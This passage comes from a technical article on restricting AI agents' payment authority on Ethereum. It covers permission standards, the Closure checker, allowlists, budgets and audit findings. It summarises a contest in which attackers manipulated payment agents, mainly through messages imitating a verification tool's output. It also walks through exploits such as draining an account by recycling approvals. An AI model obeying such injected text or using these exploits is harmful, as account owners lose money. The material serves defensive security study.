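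An application can ask for a delegation through ERC-7715, another draft standard. It sends the wallet a request stating the permission it wants and any rules, such as an expiry time, and the user approves or rejects the request in the wallet. Isailovic, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7715*, note that the wallet may grant a different permission from the one requested. In their example, an application requests a small allowance of ether with an expiry time and forbids the wallet to adjust the allowance. The sample reply grants 65,536 times as much and contains no expiry. The sums are trivial and the mismatch is probably a slip, but it shows why software should check the permission it receives instead of assuming it matches the request.

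MetaMask already offers ERC-7715 to users of its browser extension as Advanced Permissions, according to its *Wallet Client actions reference*. ERC-7715 is a draft, which is not unusual. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents were final, and points out that many draft standards are already in use.

### Comparing a permission with what the owner approved

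You et al. give the example of a person who tells an agent to buy a coffee subscription from a shop called Bean & Byte for at most 25 USDC, on the network Base, by Friday. The wallet receives a request to sign an EIP-2612 permit with the shop's address as spender, 25 USDC as the amount and Friday as the deadline, so everything on the screen matches the instructions. But the permit creates an approval that lasts beyond Friday. If someone steals the shop's key a month later and the shop has not drawn the money, the thief can send the 25 USDC to any address.

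To state exactly what went wrong, the paper defines a mandate, M, as five things the owner approved:

M = (c, a, Y, κ, [t₀, t₁])

Here c is the blockchain, a the asset, Y the set of permitted payees, κ the most the agent may spend in total, and t₀ and t₁ the start and end of the permitted period. A sequence of transfers satisfies M if every transfer is on chain c, in asset a, to a payee in Y and within the period, and the amounts total at most κ. In the coffee example, Y contains only the shop and κ is 25 USDC.

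The authority closure of a signed permission p, written Auth(p), is the set of every sequence of transfers out of the owner's account that someone holding p could cause. It takes the contracts as they are, along with any approvals already in place, but assumes no further signature from the owner. It also assumes that the agent, the shop and any intermediary may all be dishonest or compromised. The permission refines the mandate if

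Auth(p) ⊆ Allowed(M)

where Allowed(M) is the set of all sequences that satisfy M. One forbidden sequence is enough to fail the test. For the coffee permit, a payment to the shop on Thursday is in both sets, while a payment to a thief next month is only in Auth(p).

You et al. also test a looser definition, which counts any transfer that a permitted payee directs as a payment to that payee. The reasoning is that a shop can pass its money on to anyone, so it hardly matters whether the shop draws the 25 USDC to its own address or sends it straight to someone else. The permit still fails under this definition because the approval doesn't expire. This matters most if the buyer cancels the order or pays in another way, because the shop can then still draw money that nobody owes it.

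From the strict definition, the paper derives a condition that it summarises as "name, cap, expire". Suppose the mandate has a fixed set of payees, a cap and an end date, and the account holds more than the cap. A permission can refine the mandate only if it

1. fixes who receives the money,
2. caps the total, and
3. keeps the transfer itself within the permitted period.

If the holder can choose the recipient, he can choose a stranger. If there is no cap on the total, he can keep drawing money until he passes κ, and if the transfer has no end date, he can wait until after t₁. Each of these produces a forbidden sequence. In the other direction, if the permission's recipients, total and period all lie within the mandate's, and the chain and asset match, every possible sequence is allowed. The proof is short, and most of the paper's work lies in reading the contracts to establish what each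 kind of permission allows:

| Signed permission | Who can receive the money | When it can move | Can it refine such a mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or EIP-2612 permit | Anyone the spender chooses | Any time until revoked | No |
| Permit2 transfer without a witness | Anyone the spender chooses | Until the deadline | No |
| Permit2 allowance | Anyone the spender chooses | Until it expires | No |
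| Permit2 transfer with a witness, through a trusted contract | The recipient in the witness | Within the signed period | Yes |
| ERC-3009 transfer | The signed recipient | Within the signed period | Yes |
| Signed ordinary transfer that the agent keeps | The signed recipient | Any time until someone submits it | No |
| ERC-7710 delegation | Depends on the caveats | Depends on the caveats | Yes, with the right caveats |

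The first row does not apply to an approval that names Permit2 itself as the spender, because Permit2 moves no tokens without a further signature. A "yes" in the last column means only that suitable values exist. An ERC-3009 transfer to the wrong address still fails, as any other transfer to the wrong address would.

### How well wallets' checks work

The researchers built these rules into Closure, a checker of about 230 lines that a wallet runs before signing. Closure works out the chain, asset, possible recipients, largest total and time window of a proposed permission and compares them with the mandate. It keeps a registry of contracts with trusted code. If a permission depends on any other contract, Closure assumes the worst case.

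To test it, the researchers generated 2,130 signed objects of 13 kinds, including transactions, permits and delegations. Some were correct translations of a mandate, and others contained a mistake or a manipulation, such as a lookalike address or a deadline set too late. The researchers then ran 62,979 short attack programs against them on a local copy of the blockchain software. The programs submitted the objects early, late or twice, spent leftover approvals and tried other recipients. For 1,680 of the 2,130 objects, at least one program moved money in a way the mandate forbade.

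They gave the same objects to simpler checks modelled on ones that wallets and payment services use:

| Check | Violating objects accepted, out of 1,680 |
|---|---|
| Compare the payee, amount, asset and chain with the mandate | 570 |
| Compare those and the displayed expiry | 295 |
| Allowlist of addresses, with checks on amount, asset and chain | 646 |
| Simulate the intended payment | 840 |
| Simulate it and reject any leftover approval | 630 |
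| Accept only suitable kinds of permission, then compare fields and expiry | 175 |
| Closure | 0 |

Closure also accepted all 450 objects that showed no violation. Simulation did worst because it tests only the use the owner intends. A permit moves no money when the wallet submits it, so a simulation shows no change in the balance.

Another common check compares a payment with the merchant's bill. In x402, a protocol for paying for web services with stablecoins, an intermediary runs this check before submitting the payment. The check applied to 780 of the violating objects and accepted 120 of them when the bill matched the mandate. It accepted 690 of them when a dishonest merchant wrote the bill, because the intermediary has no access to what the owner approved.

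The most striking violations are the 265 objects that passed both the field-and-expiry comparison and the address allowlist. They vary in seriousness. Ninety were permits or Permit2 permissions that named the payee as spender, like the coffee permit. One was a permit for 285.09 USDC whose deadline fell within the mandate, yet an attack program sent the whole sum to its own address 30 days after the mandate expired. Thirty were pairs of authorisations that let a merchant collect the same payment twice. Another 90 allowed a payment to start too early, and the last 55 exceeded the cap by only a few of the token's smallest units.

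The researchers also connected Closure to x402's own client software. A purchase for 25 USDC went through. Closure blocked the signature on a 25 USDC payment to another payee and on a 26 USDC payment to the right shop, although the client's spending limit was 40 USDC.

Closure's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same researchers wrote both the checker and most of the attacks. During development the checker and the test software sometimes gave different results, and each time the researchers traced the fault to the test software and fixed it. The final agreement comes from cases they had already used to debug the tests. As a partly independent check, they had a standard testing tool generate its own attacks on 71 sampled objects. It found violations in 49 of the 56 bad ones and in none that Closure had accepted. Because it missed the other seven, its failure to find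 an attack doesn't prove that none exists.

The stronger support is a mathematical proof that every permission Closure accepts stays within the mandate. The proof assumes that the registered contracts behave as described and that the owner has no other dangerous approvals in place. It also assumes that an ordinary transfer takes effect at once, but a real one can wait in a queue until after the deadline. The test doesn't measure how often agents sign bad permissions, because the researchers generated the examples and chose the mistakes themselves.

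### Ways round an allowlist

A delegation can name the right recipient and still let the money go elsewhere. The functions "transfer" and "approve" both take an address first and an amount second. Suppose the business allows calls to the USDC contract and requires the first argument to be its supplier's address, but doesn't limit which functions the agent can call. A misled agent can then approve the supplier to draw 2,000 USDC. The delegation expires after seven days, but the approval remains, and a thief who obtains the supplier's key a month later can send the 2,000 USDC to himself. The owner can prevent this by permitting only "transfer". MetaMask's caveats that cap token transfers already impose that restriction.

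An allowlist of contracts records addresses, but the code behind an address can change. Many developers use a proxy, as USDC does. A proxy is a contract with a permanent address that passes each call to a second contract, which the developers can replace. Suppose the business has checked that its exchange delivers purchases to the address in the recipient argument. If the exchange's operator, or a thief with the operator's key, installs code that ignores this argument, the agent's next trade will pass every check and the ether will go to a stranger. The new code could also use the exchange's standing approval to take the business's USDC without waiting for the agent to trade. If the business has approved 1,000 USDC, it could lose all of it. Approving only the exact amount of each trade would leave nothing to take between trades. Comparing the code at the listed address with a saved copy won't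 detect the change, because the proxy's own code stays the same.

You et al. claim that an out-of-date registry "costs usability and never safety". This is true of a contract missing from the registry, which Closure rejects, but not of a registered contract whose developer has changed its code, because Closure would keep applying the old description.

Changed code is even more dangerous if the owner permits a delegatecall, which runs another contract's code as if it were part of the account. Zodiac Roles lets the owner allow this for each permitted contract. Code that runs this way can act with the account's full powers, whatever the rest of the allowlist contains. An owner should permit delegatecalls only to contracts that nobody can alter and that do one narrow job.

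Permitted actions can also combine into a result the owner would have refused, sometimes because of how the list is structured. MetaMask uses separate caveats for contracts and functions, and a call passes both if its contract is on one list and its function is on the other. Suppose the owner wants the agent only to transfer USDC and to approve spending of wrapped ether. If both token contracts are on one list and both functions are on the other, the agent can also transfer wrapped ether and approve spending of USDC. Zodiac Roles avoids this by listing the permitted functions separately for each contract.

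In other cases each action is harmless on its own, but the total is too large. An agent signs an ERC-3009 transfer of 25 USDC for the coffee, receives no reply from the shop, and signs another. Each transfer matches what the owner approved, but the shop can collect both and receive 50 USDC. Closure rejected such pairs because it received both signatures together and added up the amounts. To catch them, a wallet that checks each signature separately has to keep a record of every authorisation it has signed that someone could still use.

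Combinations are harder to foresee when one action makes another possible. Suppose an account lets the agent deposit wrapped ether with a lending service, borrow USDC against it and pay suppliers. The owner might have a good reason to allow each action, but together they let the agent pay bills with borrowed money, and the service can sell the ether if its price falls too far. Each call is allowed on its own, so an allowlist can block the combination only by removing one of the calls. The owner also needs a rule about the result, such as requiring the account's debt to be zero after every action. Closure's proof doesn't cover groups of signatures in which one enables another.

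### Attacks on agents behind an allowlist

You and colleagues tested permissions, with no language model involved. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, tested what happens when people try to talk an agent into paying the wrong recipient. Between March and August 2026, Uchibeke ran a public contest with $6,500 in prizes, in which contestants attacked a payment agent in a simulated bank. Uchibeke then replayed 4,371 of their attempts against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In half of the set-ups, the bank carried out whatever transfer the model requested. In the other half, a program first compared each transfer with a written policy. The attempts came from five levels of the contest, each with its own policy:

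| Level | Policy | Transfers checked | Transfers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any recipient, up to $50,000 | 1,928 | 16 |
| 2 | Three approved recipients, up to $2,500 | 683 | 106 |
| 3 | One approved recipient, up to $500, with a daily cap | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | One approved recipient, up to $1,000, with caps and an audit code | 24,951 | 79 |
| 5 | No payments | 9,385 | 9,385 |

At levels 2 to 4, where the policy distinguished between recipients, the models without the check paid an unapproved recipient in 140 of 76,842 trials, or about one in 550. With the check, they did so in none of 69,297 trials. Of the 187 transfers the check refused at these levels, 148 were to a forbidden recipient.

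The result of zero violations is nearly true by definition, because the check and the benchmark use the same list of recipients. Only a bug or a way around the check could have produced a violation. The 140 failures without the check are more informative. In 112 of them, the attacker had typed a message that imitated the output of the bank's verification tool and showed a new recipient as approved. This worked on seven of the 14 models. It could not affect the check, which compared the recipient with the list and ignored the conversation.

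Five models never paid an unapproved recipient even without the check, but this is weak evidence that an owner could rely on choosing a better model instead. The failures came from only 24 of 790 contest sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. A model that resisted these few successful attackers could still fail against others.

The check also allowed many payments that attackers had prompted. In 25,370 trials with the check at levels 2 to 4, a payment succeeded, always to an approved recipient. Most of these trials were at level 4, where the agent had instructions to process documented transfers to that recipient. Uchibeke did not judge whether each payment was legitimate, and a list of recipients is not enough to determine this because it does not include what the owner owes.

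Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, and has published the data so that others can recompute the results. The check ran as ordinary software in front of a simulated bank, so the experiment doesn't test whether a smart contract would enforce the same policy correctly. At level 4, the program also required a code, a requirement that the company's published policy does not enforce.

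### The cost of a strict list

An allowlist blocks useful actions as well as harmful ones, though neither study measures how often this happens in ordinary use. Every request in Uchibeke's benchmark came from an attack, so the benchmark can't show how often the check refuses honest customers. In the Notre Dame test, the allowlist of addresses wrongly refused 108 of the 450 acceptable objects (24%) and accepted 646 bad ones. For instance, it refused the unlimited approvals to Permit2 that x402 uses, even though they move no money without a further signature, but accepted permits that let a supplier send money anywhere.

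A more precise check needs more information, which someone has to keep up to date. When You and colleagues removed Closure's registry of settlement contracts, it wrongly refused 150 of the 450 acceptable objects. When they removed its rules for interpreting caveats, it refused all 60 acceptable delegations.

ENS, the organisation behind a naming system for Ethereum addresses, is an example of maintaining an allowlist when many people own the money. The firm karpatkey uses Zodiac Roles to manage ENS's endowment, which is the account in the Balancer example above. ENS's members must vote to change the firm's permissions. *Endowment permissions to karpatkey*, a proposal by coltron.eth, sets out the eighth update to the list. It would let karpatkey buy and sell the token GHO, sell the token FLUID and claim one kind of reward, and would remove its permission to claim and transfer the token SPK.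 The proposal was to go through a discussion call and an outside review before the vote.

An earlier proposal, ENS's *Roles Modifier V2 Migration & Updates to Endowment Permissions*, moved the list to a new version of the module and removed obsolete actions. In *Auditing Steps*, a guide to reviewing such changes, reviewers first confirm that the existing policy is the same in both versions of the module, then check every permission added, removed or altered. Reviewers also need to check changes outside the list. According to *Self Audit*, the third update also contained token approvals, which the manager needed in order to use the new contracts.

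The business would have far less work keeping its allowlist up to date. Its owner can add a third supplier with one transaction, and the list might not change again for a year. A trading agent that looks for opportunities in new tokens every day would be delayed much more often, because the owner must approve each new token first. If the owner instead permits any token, the agent can buy one that a thief created that morning.

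Some systems reduce the conflict by delaying unlisted actions instead of forbidding them. Spectra's *Access Control / Permissions* describes investment vaults whose managers can carry out listed actions immediately, while certain other actions require a delay and a guardian's verification. The business could do the same for new suppliers, with a delay of, say, 24 hours. On Monday the agent could propose paying an unfamiliar invoice, and the supplier would have the money on Tuesday if the guardian found nothing wrong.

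## Budgets

An allowlist limits where the agent can send money but not how much, so a supplier on the list could still receive the whole 2,000 USDC for a bill of 120. A budget caps the amount, and a contract has to record past spending to enforce most kinds of budget. Xia and colleagues define a permission as a function that takes the agent, the transaction and the current state of the blockchain, and returns "allow" or "deny". Under a daily budget, a contract may allow a request in the morning but deny the same request in the afternoon because the agent has spent more by then.

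| Kind of budget | Example | What the contract stores besides the cap | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per action | 120 USDC per payment | Nothing | Any number of payments |
| Fixed period | 200 USDC a day, starting at midnight | The current day and the total spent in it | 400 USDC within minutes of midnight |
| Rolling period | 200 USDC in any 24 hours | Every payment of the last 24 hours | 200 USDC every 24 hours for as long as the key works |
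| Lifetime total | 1,500 USDC until the key expires | The total so far | 1,500 USDC in the first minute |
| Number of actions | Three payments a day | The current day and the number so far | Three payments of any size |

A cap on each action prevents one large mistake but not repeated smaller ones. With the cap of 60,000 LOBSTAR suggested above, Lobstar Wilde could still have given away its 52 million tokens in 867 transfers. Owners can combine caps to prevent this. For example, an agent limited to three payments a day of up to 120 USDC each can spend at most 360 USDC a day.

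### Fixed periods and Coinbase's Spend Permissions

To enforce a budget over a fixed period, a contract divides time into windows of equal length and runs a check like this before each payment:

```
window = floor((now - start) / period)
if window > saved_window:
    saved_window = window
    spent = 0
if spent + amount > cap: revert
spent = spent + amount
send the payment
```

A contract can't run by itself at midnight, so it resets the day's spending total when the first payment request of the new day arrives. It also adds each payment to the total before sending the money. Sending ether can run code in the recipient's contract, and that code could otherwise trigger a second payment before the first is counted against the budget.

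The exchange company Coinbase offers a contract of this kind on Base, Ethereum and four other main networks. Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* lists payments by agents among its uses. It works as follows:

1. The owner approves a permission that names the account, the spender (here the agent), one token, an allowance per period, the length of the period, and a start and end time.
2. When the agent needs money, it calls the contract with the permission and an amount.
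3. The contract checks the approval and the time, and refuses if the amount would take the current period's total over the allowance.
4. Otherwise it transfers the tokens from the owner's account to the agent.

The contract always sends the money to the spender, and its reference, Base's *Spend Permissions*, lists no field for any other recipient. An agent named as the spender can then pay anyone with the money. To limit payments to two suppliers, a business would have to name as the spender a contract that can pay only those two.

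Money the agent has drawn but not spent builds up outside the owner's account. If the agent draws 200 USDC a day and spends 50, it holds 1,500 USDC after ten days. Revoking the permission stops further draws but doesn't return the unspent money.

The allowance, like the amount in a transfer, is a whole number of the token's smallest units. Ether has eighteen decimal places and USDC has six, so a program that used ether's scale for a 200 USDC allowance would set a cap of 200 trillion USDC.

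A correct counter does not protect an account if an attacker can bypass the check on who approved the permission. Cantina's *Coinbase Spend Permissions Contract Audit* reported two critical issues of this type. In the version it reviewed, an attacker could use malicious input to bypass checks on an account's owners and drain the account.

### The reset problem

Suppose the business's agent pays 200 USDC at 23:58 and another 200 at 00:01. Each payment fits within its own day's budget, but 400 USDC leave the account in three minutes. This makes little difference to the total over a month, but it matters when the owner reacts quickly. If the first payment sets off an alarm and the business cancels the key within an hour, it has lost 400 USDC instead of 200. A thief can easily find out when the budget resets. Base's *getPermissionStatus* describes a function that looks up the amount left under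 a Coinbase permission and the start of the next period, both of which are public.

A rolling budget counts everything the agent has paid in the last 24 hours, whatever the date:

```
for each (time, paid) in payments where time <= now - period:
    spent = spent - paid
    delete the entry
if spent + amount > cap: revert
spent = spent + amount
add (now, amount) to payments
send the payment
```

After the payment at 23:58, the contract would refuse any other until 23:58 the next day.

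A rolling budget costs more because it needs more storage, which is one of the most expensive things a contract can use. Coinbase's contract stores only the current period's start, its end and the amount spent. These take 48, 48 and 160 bits, exactly filling one 256-bit unit of Ethereum's storage. A rolling budget needs an entry for every recent payment. An agent that pays 0.01 USDC for each web request could make 20,000 payments a day within a budget of 200 USDC, and the contract would have to store and later delete an entry for each one.

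There are cheaper approximations:

- The contract can keep hourly totals and add up the current hour and the previous 24. This needs only 25 numbers and never allows more than 200 USDC in 24 hours, but a payment can count against the budget for up to an hour too long.
- The budget can refill gradually, at 200 USDC a day up to a maximum of 200. This needs two numbers and prevents the double payment at midnight. However, an agent could spend 200 USDC at once and another 200 over the following day as the budget refills.
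- The owner can keep the fixed period and halve the cap. With 100 USDC a day, no more than 200 can leave in any 24 hours, but on an ordinary day the agent has only 100 to spend.

Some spending limits described as "rolling" actually reset at the end of each period. Starknet Agentic uses the word for its limit on session keys, which resets after 86,400 seconds. Coinbase advertises "advanced rolling windows", but its contract keeps one total and resets it every period. An owner can test a limit by making two payments on a test network that together exceed it, one just before the reset and one just after.

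### The most that can leave the account

Let p be the cap per period and n the number of windows that overlap the permission's life. Let B be the balance at the start and T everything that arrives later, including top-ups, gifts and the proceeds of trades. Then

total payments ≤ min(p × n, B + T)

Every payment falls in one window and no window allows more than p, which gives the first bound. The second holds because the account can't pay out money it doesn't have.

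The number of windows can be larger than it seems. A 30-day permission that starts at noon on the first of the month ends at noon on the 31st. If the daily windows start at midnight, it touches half of the first day, 29 whole days and half of the last, which makes 31 windows. In general, for windows of length D counted from a time s, a permission that runs from t₀ up to but not including t₁ touches

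n = ⌈(t₁ − s) / D⌉ − ⌊(t₀ − s) / D⌋

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ round the first fraction up, and ⌊ ⌋ round the second down. With time measured in days from the first midnight, the example gives ⌈30.5⌉ − ⌊0.5⌋ = 31 − 0 = 31.

A cap of 200 USDC a day would allow the agent to spend 6,200 USDC over the month. In the running example, the balance of 2,000 USDC is the lower limit. If the business added 5,000 USDC during the month, 7,000 USDC would be available and the cap would become the lower limit.

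Under Coinbase's contract, a 30-day permission with daily windows can cover either 30 or 31 of them, because the windows are counted from the permission's start time. If the owner sets the start to the moment of approval, there are exactly 30, since Base specifies that the end time is excluded. In an example from Coinbase, the start is zero, which means midnight UTC on 1 January 1970 on a blockchain's clock. Daily windows then begin at midnight UTC, so a 30-day permission approved at noon touches 31 of them.

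The same example has an end time almost nine million years away. An owner who copied it would have a daily cap but, for practical purposes, no limit on the total except the money in the account. The checker from You et al. calculates the total by multiplying the cap by the number of periods, and counts it as unlimited if the permission never ends. An owner can also add a lifetime cap to a daily cap, which limits the total directly.

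### Payments, trading volume and losses

A budget can count money paid to others, the volume of trades, or the loss on them. The same event can affect these totals quite differently:

| Event | Payments out | Trading volume | Net trading loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a supplier 120 USDC | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| It pays 1,000 USDC for wrapped ether worth 900 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| It holds 0.4 wrapped ether while the price falls from 2,500 to 2,250 USDC | 0 | 0 | 100 |
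| It buys 1,000 USDC worth of wrapped ether and sells it at the same price, paying a 0.3% fee each time | 0 | About 2,000 | About 6 |

A cap of 200 USDC on payments would not stop the bad purchase in the second row. A cap on trading volume would not stop the loss in the third, because the agent made no trade that day. A cap of 100 USDC on net losses would let the agent repeat the last row about 16 times, with a total volume of more than 30,000 USDC, and would not limit payments to suppliers. Because this cap counts net losses, an agent that has already gained 300 USDC could lose 400 before reaching it. Slippage and the other ways that trades lose money need their own limits.

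The contract must also distinguish payments from trades. If it counts every outgoing USDC as spending, a daily budget of 200 USDC will block a 1,000 USDC purchase of ether that the business permits. The business needs separate counters for transfers to suppliers and trades on the exchange.

### Circle's caps on agent wallets

Circle, the company that issues USDC, offers wallets for agents with caps on USDC and on EURC, its euro stablecoin. Circle checks each request an agent sends through its service and rejects those that exceed a cap. By default, a wallet can move up to 100 USDC a month. A user who wants different limits must set one each per transaction, per day, per week and per month, and none may be larger than the next. The user confirms the change with a code sent by email.

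Circle describes the periods for its spending caps as rolling. Its *Skill*, a set of instructions for agents that help users set these caps, gives an example with limits of 1,000 USDC per transaction, 5,000 a day, 20,000 a week and 50,000 a month. Under these limits, a thief could take 5,000 USDC a day for four days, in payments of 1,000, and would then have to wait until the weekly cap allowed more. By repeating this, he could reach the monthly cap after fifteen days and fifty payments.

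Circle counts token approvals at their full amount when the agent submits them, so a trade counts once, at its approval. Each cap therefore limits payments and trading volume together. If an agent with a daily cap of 1,000 USDC buys ether for 500, sells it and buys again for 500, it uses up the day's cap even though the wallet still has nearly all its value.

The caps also leave some spending uncounted. Circle lets the wallets hold ether and other tokens, but the caps cover only USDC and EURC. Circle warns that a spender can use an existing approval outside Circle's service, where none of these checks apply. It also warns that the caps don't apply to a wallet the user imports with a private key. They don't apply on test networks either, so a developer can't test them without putting real money at risk.

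### Several agents and several chains

When several agents work for one owner, the total they can spend depends on whether one counter tracks all their spending. Separate delegations have separate counters, so the agents can together spend the sum of their daily caps. MetaMask's *Allowance exceeded* explains that the company's contracts record spending under each delegation's hash, an identifier computed from its contents.

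An owner can create a second budget by accident. Coinbase's software automatically generates a random number, called a salt, for each permission, so two otherwise identical permissions can exist side by side. If the business's program creates a permission, receives no reply and tries again, the agent may end up with two budgets of 200 USDC. Circle allows five agent wallets per user and caps each wallet separately, so five wallets with the default cap could together move 500 USDC a month.

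A shared counter keeps two agents within their total budget even if they pay at the same moment. Suppose both see that 80 USDC is left and both send a payment of 80. The blockchain carries out one payment first and the other fails, though someone still has to pay the failed transaction's fee. To stop one agent from using up the whole day's budget, the owner can also cap each agent at 150 USDC of the shared 200, which leaves at least 50 for the other.

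A shared counter is much harder to keep across different blockchains. A contract on Base can't directly read a total kept on Ethereum. Coinbase's contract has the same address on all six of its main networks, but it keeps a separate total on each. If the business grants the agent 200 USDC a day on each network and has the money there, the agent can spend 1,200 USDC a day. The owner can divide the budget in advance, say 100 USDC on Base and 100 on Ethereum, but then any allowance left on one can't be used on the other.

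Circle avoids this problem because it receives the requests for every network. A user can cap total spending across all the Ethereum-compatible networks Circle supports, and set a lower cap for any one of them. For example, a user could let the agent spend 200 USDC a day in total, but no more than 50 of it on Base. The user has to rely on Circle's service to track spending, whereas Coinbase's contract tracks it on the blockchain.

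### Budgets in dollars

Owners tend to think of budgets in dollars. human.tech's *Policy Controls* describes an agent wallet with a daily dollar limit and suggests starting at $50. A transaction that would exceed the limit needs the owner's approval, so the limit works only if the owner reads each request before approving it.

A contract needs a price feed to enforce a dollar budget on ether. The feed is another contract, to which outside parties post current prices, and the budget is only as accurate as the feed. If the feed still reports ether at $2,500 after the price has risen to $3,000, a $200 budget allows 0.08 ether, worth $240. An error in the feed's settings can be far more expensive. If the feed reported $2.50 when ether was worth $2,500, the same budget would allow 80 ether, worth $200,000. Xia and colleagues mention a misconfigured price feed at the lending service Moonwell that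 led to a loss of $1.78 million.

A thief may also be able to manipulate the price that the contract uses. Suppose the contract reads it from the pool described earlier, with 1,000,000 USDC and 400 wrapped ether. The thief sells 400 wrapped ether into the pool, which lowers its price from 2,500 to 625 USDC. The $200 budget now allows 0.32 ether instead of 0.08. He has the agent send him the 0.32 ether, then buys back the 400 he sold. At a fee of 0.3%, the two trades would cost him about 4,500 USDC. That is far more than the extra $600 he gains from one account, but thousands of accounts might use the same feed, and he could profit if he stole from enough of them at once. An average price over several hours is harder to manipulate, but it lags behind the current price.

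The contract also needs a rule for when the price feed stops updating. If the contract refuses all payments, the business can't pay its bills. If it uses the last known price and the market is moving fast, the agent can spend much more than the budget was meant to allow. The business avoids these problems by setting its budget and making its payments in USDC.

### Network fees

An agent account often pays a network fee in ether for each action, and a budget in USDC doesn't limit these fees. A thief with the agent key could run his own bundler, submit requests with very high fees and collect them.

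*Session Key Supported Permissions*, by the wallet-software company Alchemy, warns that a compromised session key could drain the account's ether through fees if they are not capped. This danger is easy to overlook because a new key's ether spending limit is zero by default, but its fees have no cap. The owner can set one or require a particular paymaster, a third party that pays the fees instead.

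Alchemy's fee cap counts the maximum fee each request could incur. Ethereum measures computation in units of gas, and each request states a maximum amount of gas and a maximum price per unit. A request for up to 300,000 gas at up to 20 billionths of an ether per unit counts as 0.006 ether, even if the actual fee is 0.0015 ether. A cap of 0.06 ether would then allow ten such requests, although 0.06 ether would cover the actual fees for forty.

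Circle pays the fees for its agent wallets, up to a limit that Circle may change. With Coinbase's contract, the agent draws money by making a call from its own account, so the fee doesn't come out of the owner's account.

### Two errors in Alchemy's session keys

*Alchemy Modular Account* (2023), an audit of Alchemy's smart-contract account by the security firm Quantstamp, describes two errors that made the spending limits on session keys ineffective. Quantstamp rated only these two of its 33 findings as high severity, and it marked both as fixed.

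The more instructive error concerned approvals. A session key could make several calls in one request, and Alchemy's code added up the spending before running any of them. It counted transfers in full, but counted an approval only to the extent that it exceeded the spender's existing one. With a limit of 200 USDC, a thief holding the key could do the following:

1. He approves his own contract to draw 200 USDC. The code counts 200, and the budget is used up.
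2. He sends a request with two calls. In one, his contract draws the 200 USDC. In the other, the account approves it for 200 again.
3. The code checks both calls in advance. His contract still has its old approval for 200, so the new one appears to add nothing, and the code counts zero.
4. The calls run. The thief has 200 USDC and a fresh approval for 200 more.

Each repetition takes another 200 USDC, so ten would empty an account holding 2,000. Limiting the key to the USDC contract would not have prevented this, because the thief could have made the account approve itself as a spender and then used that approval to send the money to his own address.

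Alchemy fixed the error by counting every approval in full, as Circle does. This can overstate spending. If an agent approves an exchange for 200 USDC, doesn't trade and then approves the same amount again, it has used 400 USDC of its budget without any money moving.

Even then, a daily budget limits how much the agent approves each day, not how much leaves the account. An agent could approve a different address for 200 USDC on each of ten days, and all ten addresses could withdraw on the last day. The total would stay within p × n, but 2,000 USDC would leave in a single day. The owner can prevent this by restricting who may receive approvals.

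The other error made keys share their permissions. The code calculated where to store each key's permissions from the key's ID number, but cut off the last four bytes. Because the IDs count up from zero, the remaining bytes were the same for roughly the first 4.3 billion keys on an account. If the business gave one key a limit of 20 USDC and then another a limit of 1,000, both would have had a limit of 1,000. Alchemy corrected the calculation.

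All 360 of Alchemy's automated tests had passed despite both errors, and Quantstamp considered the code's quality high. A test that only checks whether the contract refuses a single payment over the limit would miss both. Testers also need to try several calls in one request and several keys on one account.

The audit also found that another component of the account could make the spending check run twice, so that a payment of 100 USDC used up 200 USDC of the budget. Alchemy fixed this as well.

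Alchemy kept a default setting that could surprise an owner. If the owner allowed a session key to call a token contract but set no spending limit for that token, the key could spend the account's entire balance of it. Quantstamp recommended a safer default, but Alchemy declined because the change would have conflicted with its fix for a problem found by another auditor.

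## Position limits and other limits on trading

A budget limits the total of an agent's payments, but a trade replaces one asset with another. If the business's agent exchanges 1,000 of the account's 2,000 USDC for 0.4 wrapped ether at the market price, the account is worth as much as before, but half of that value now rises and falls with the price of ether. Whether the agent should be allowed to buy more depends on what the account already holds, so trading limits must be based on the state of the account, and often on market prices too.

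| Limit | What it caps | What the contract must read | When it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position size | The amount of one asset the account holds or owes | The balance, open orders and deposits elsewhere | Before the trade if its size is known, otherwise after |
| Concentration | The share of the account's value in one asset or market | Every balance, and a price for each asset | After |
| Leverage | The value of the positions relative to the owner's money behind them | Positions, debts, collateral and prices | After |
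| Slippage | The loss against an expected price | The amounts given and received, sometimes a price feed | After |
| Order rate | The number of orders in a period, or the wait between them | The time and a record of recent orders | Before |

The contract can check a trading limit after the trade and still protect the money, because it can undo the trade if the check fails. Most of these checks, like price checks, belong in the execution round, since the balance may change after validation.

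### Why a cap on each order does not limit a position

Suppose the contract refuses any order above 200 USDC but has no other rule. Ten orders of 200 make 2,000, and the whole account is in ether. To limit the position, the contract has to count what the account already has:

h + o + q ≤ L

The contract accepts a new buy order only if the current holding, the open buy orders and the new order add up to no more than the limit. If the limit is 1,000 USDC and the agent holds no ether, the contract accepts five orders of 200 USDC and refuses the sixth. Counting open orders matters on exchanges where an order can wait for a buyer or seller. If the contract counted only holdings, the agent could place ten of these orders before any were filled, and all ten might then go through in the same minute, putting it at twice the limit.

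Deposits can hide a position. An agent could buy 0.4 wrapped ether, deposit it with a lending service, and then buy another 0.4, because the token contract would show that the account holds none. Enzyme is a platform for investment funds run by smart contracts, and its *Known Risks & Mitigations* describes a related danger, that a fund's manager can move assets into positions outside the main vault, where investors can't redeem them. The owner of an agent account must either count such deposits towards the limit or keep them off the allowlist.

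A position limit can be set on the amount of a token, its current value or its purchase cost. A limit of 0.4 wrapped ether needs no price feed, but the sum at risk changes with the price. A limit of 1,000 USDC in current value lets an agent that has reached it buy more when the price falls. Suppose the agent buys 0.4 ether at 2,500 USDC. If the price drops to 2,000, the holding is worth 800 USDC and the agent may spend another 200. If the price then drops to 1,000, its 0.5 ether is worth 500 USDC and it may spend 500 more. It has now spent 1,700 USDC on ether under a limit of 1,000. (The business's rule that stops trading after a loss of 100 USDC would have halted trading before the second purchase.) A limit on the purchase cost prevents this, but the contract must record what the agent paid.

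A rise in price can push a position above a value limit without any trade. At 3,000 USDC per token, the original 0.4 tokens are worth 1,200 USDC. The contract should then refuse further purchases but still allow sales, including partial sales that leave the position above the limit.

### Concentration and leverage

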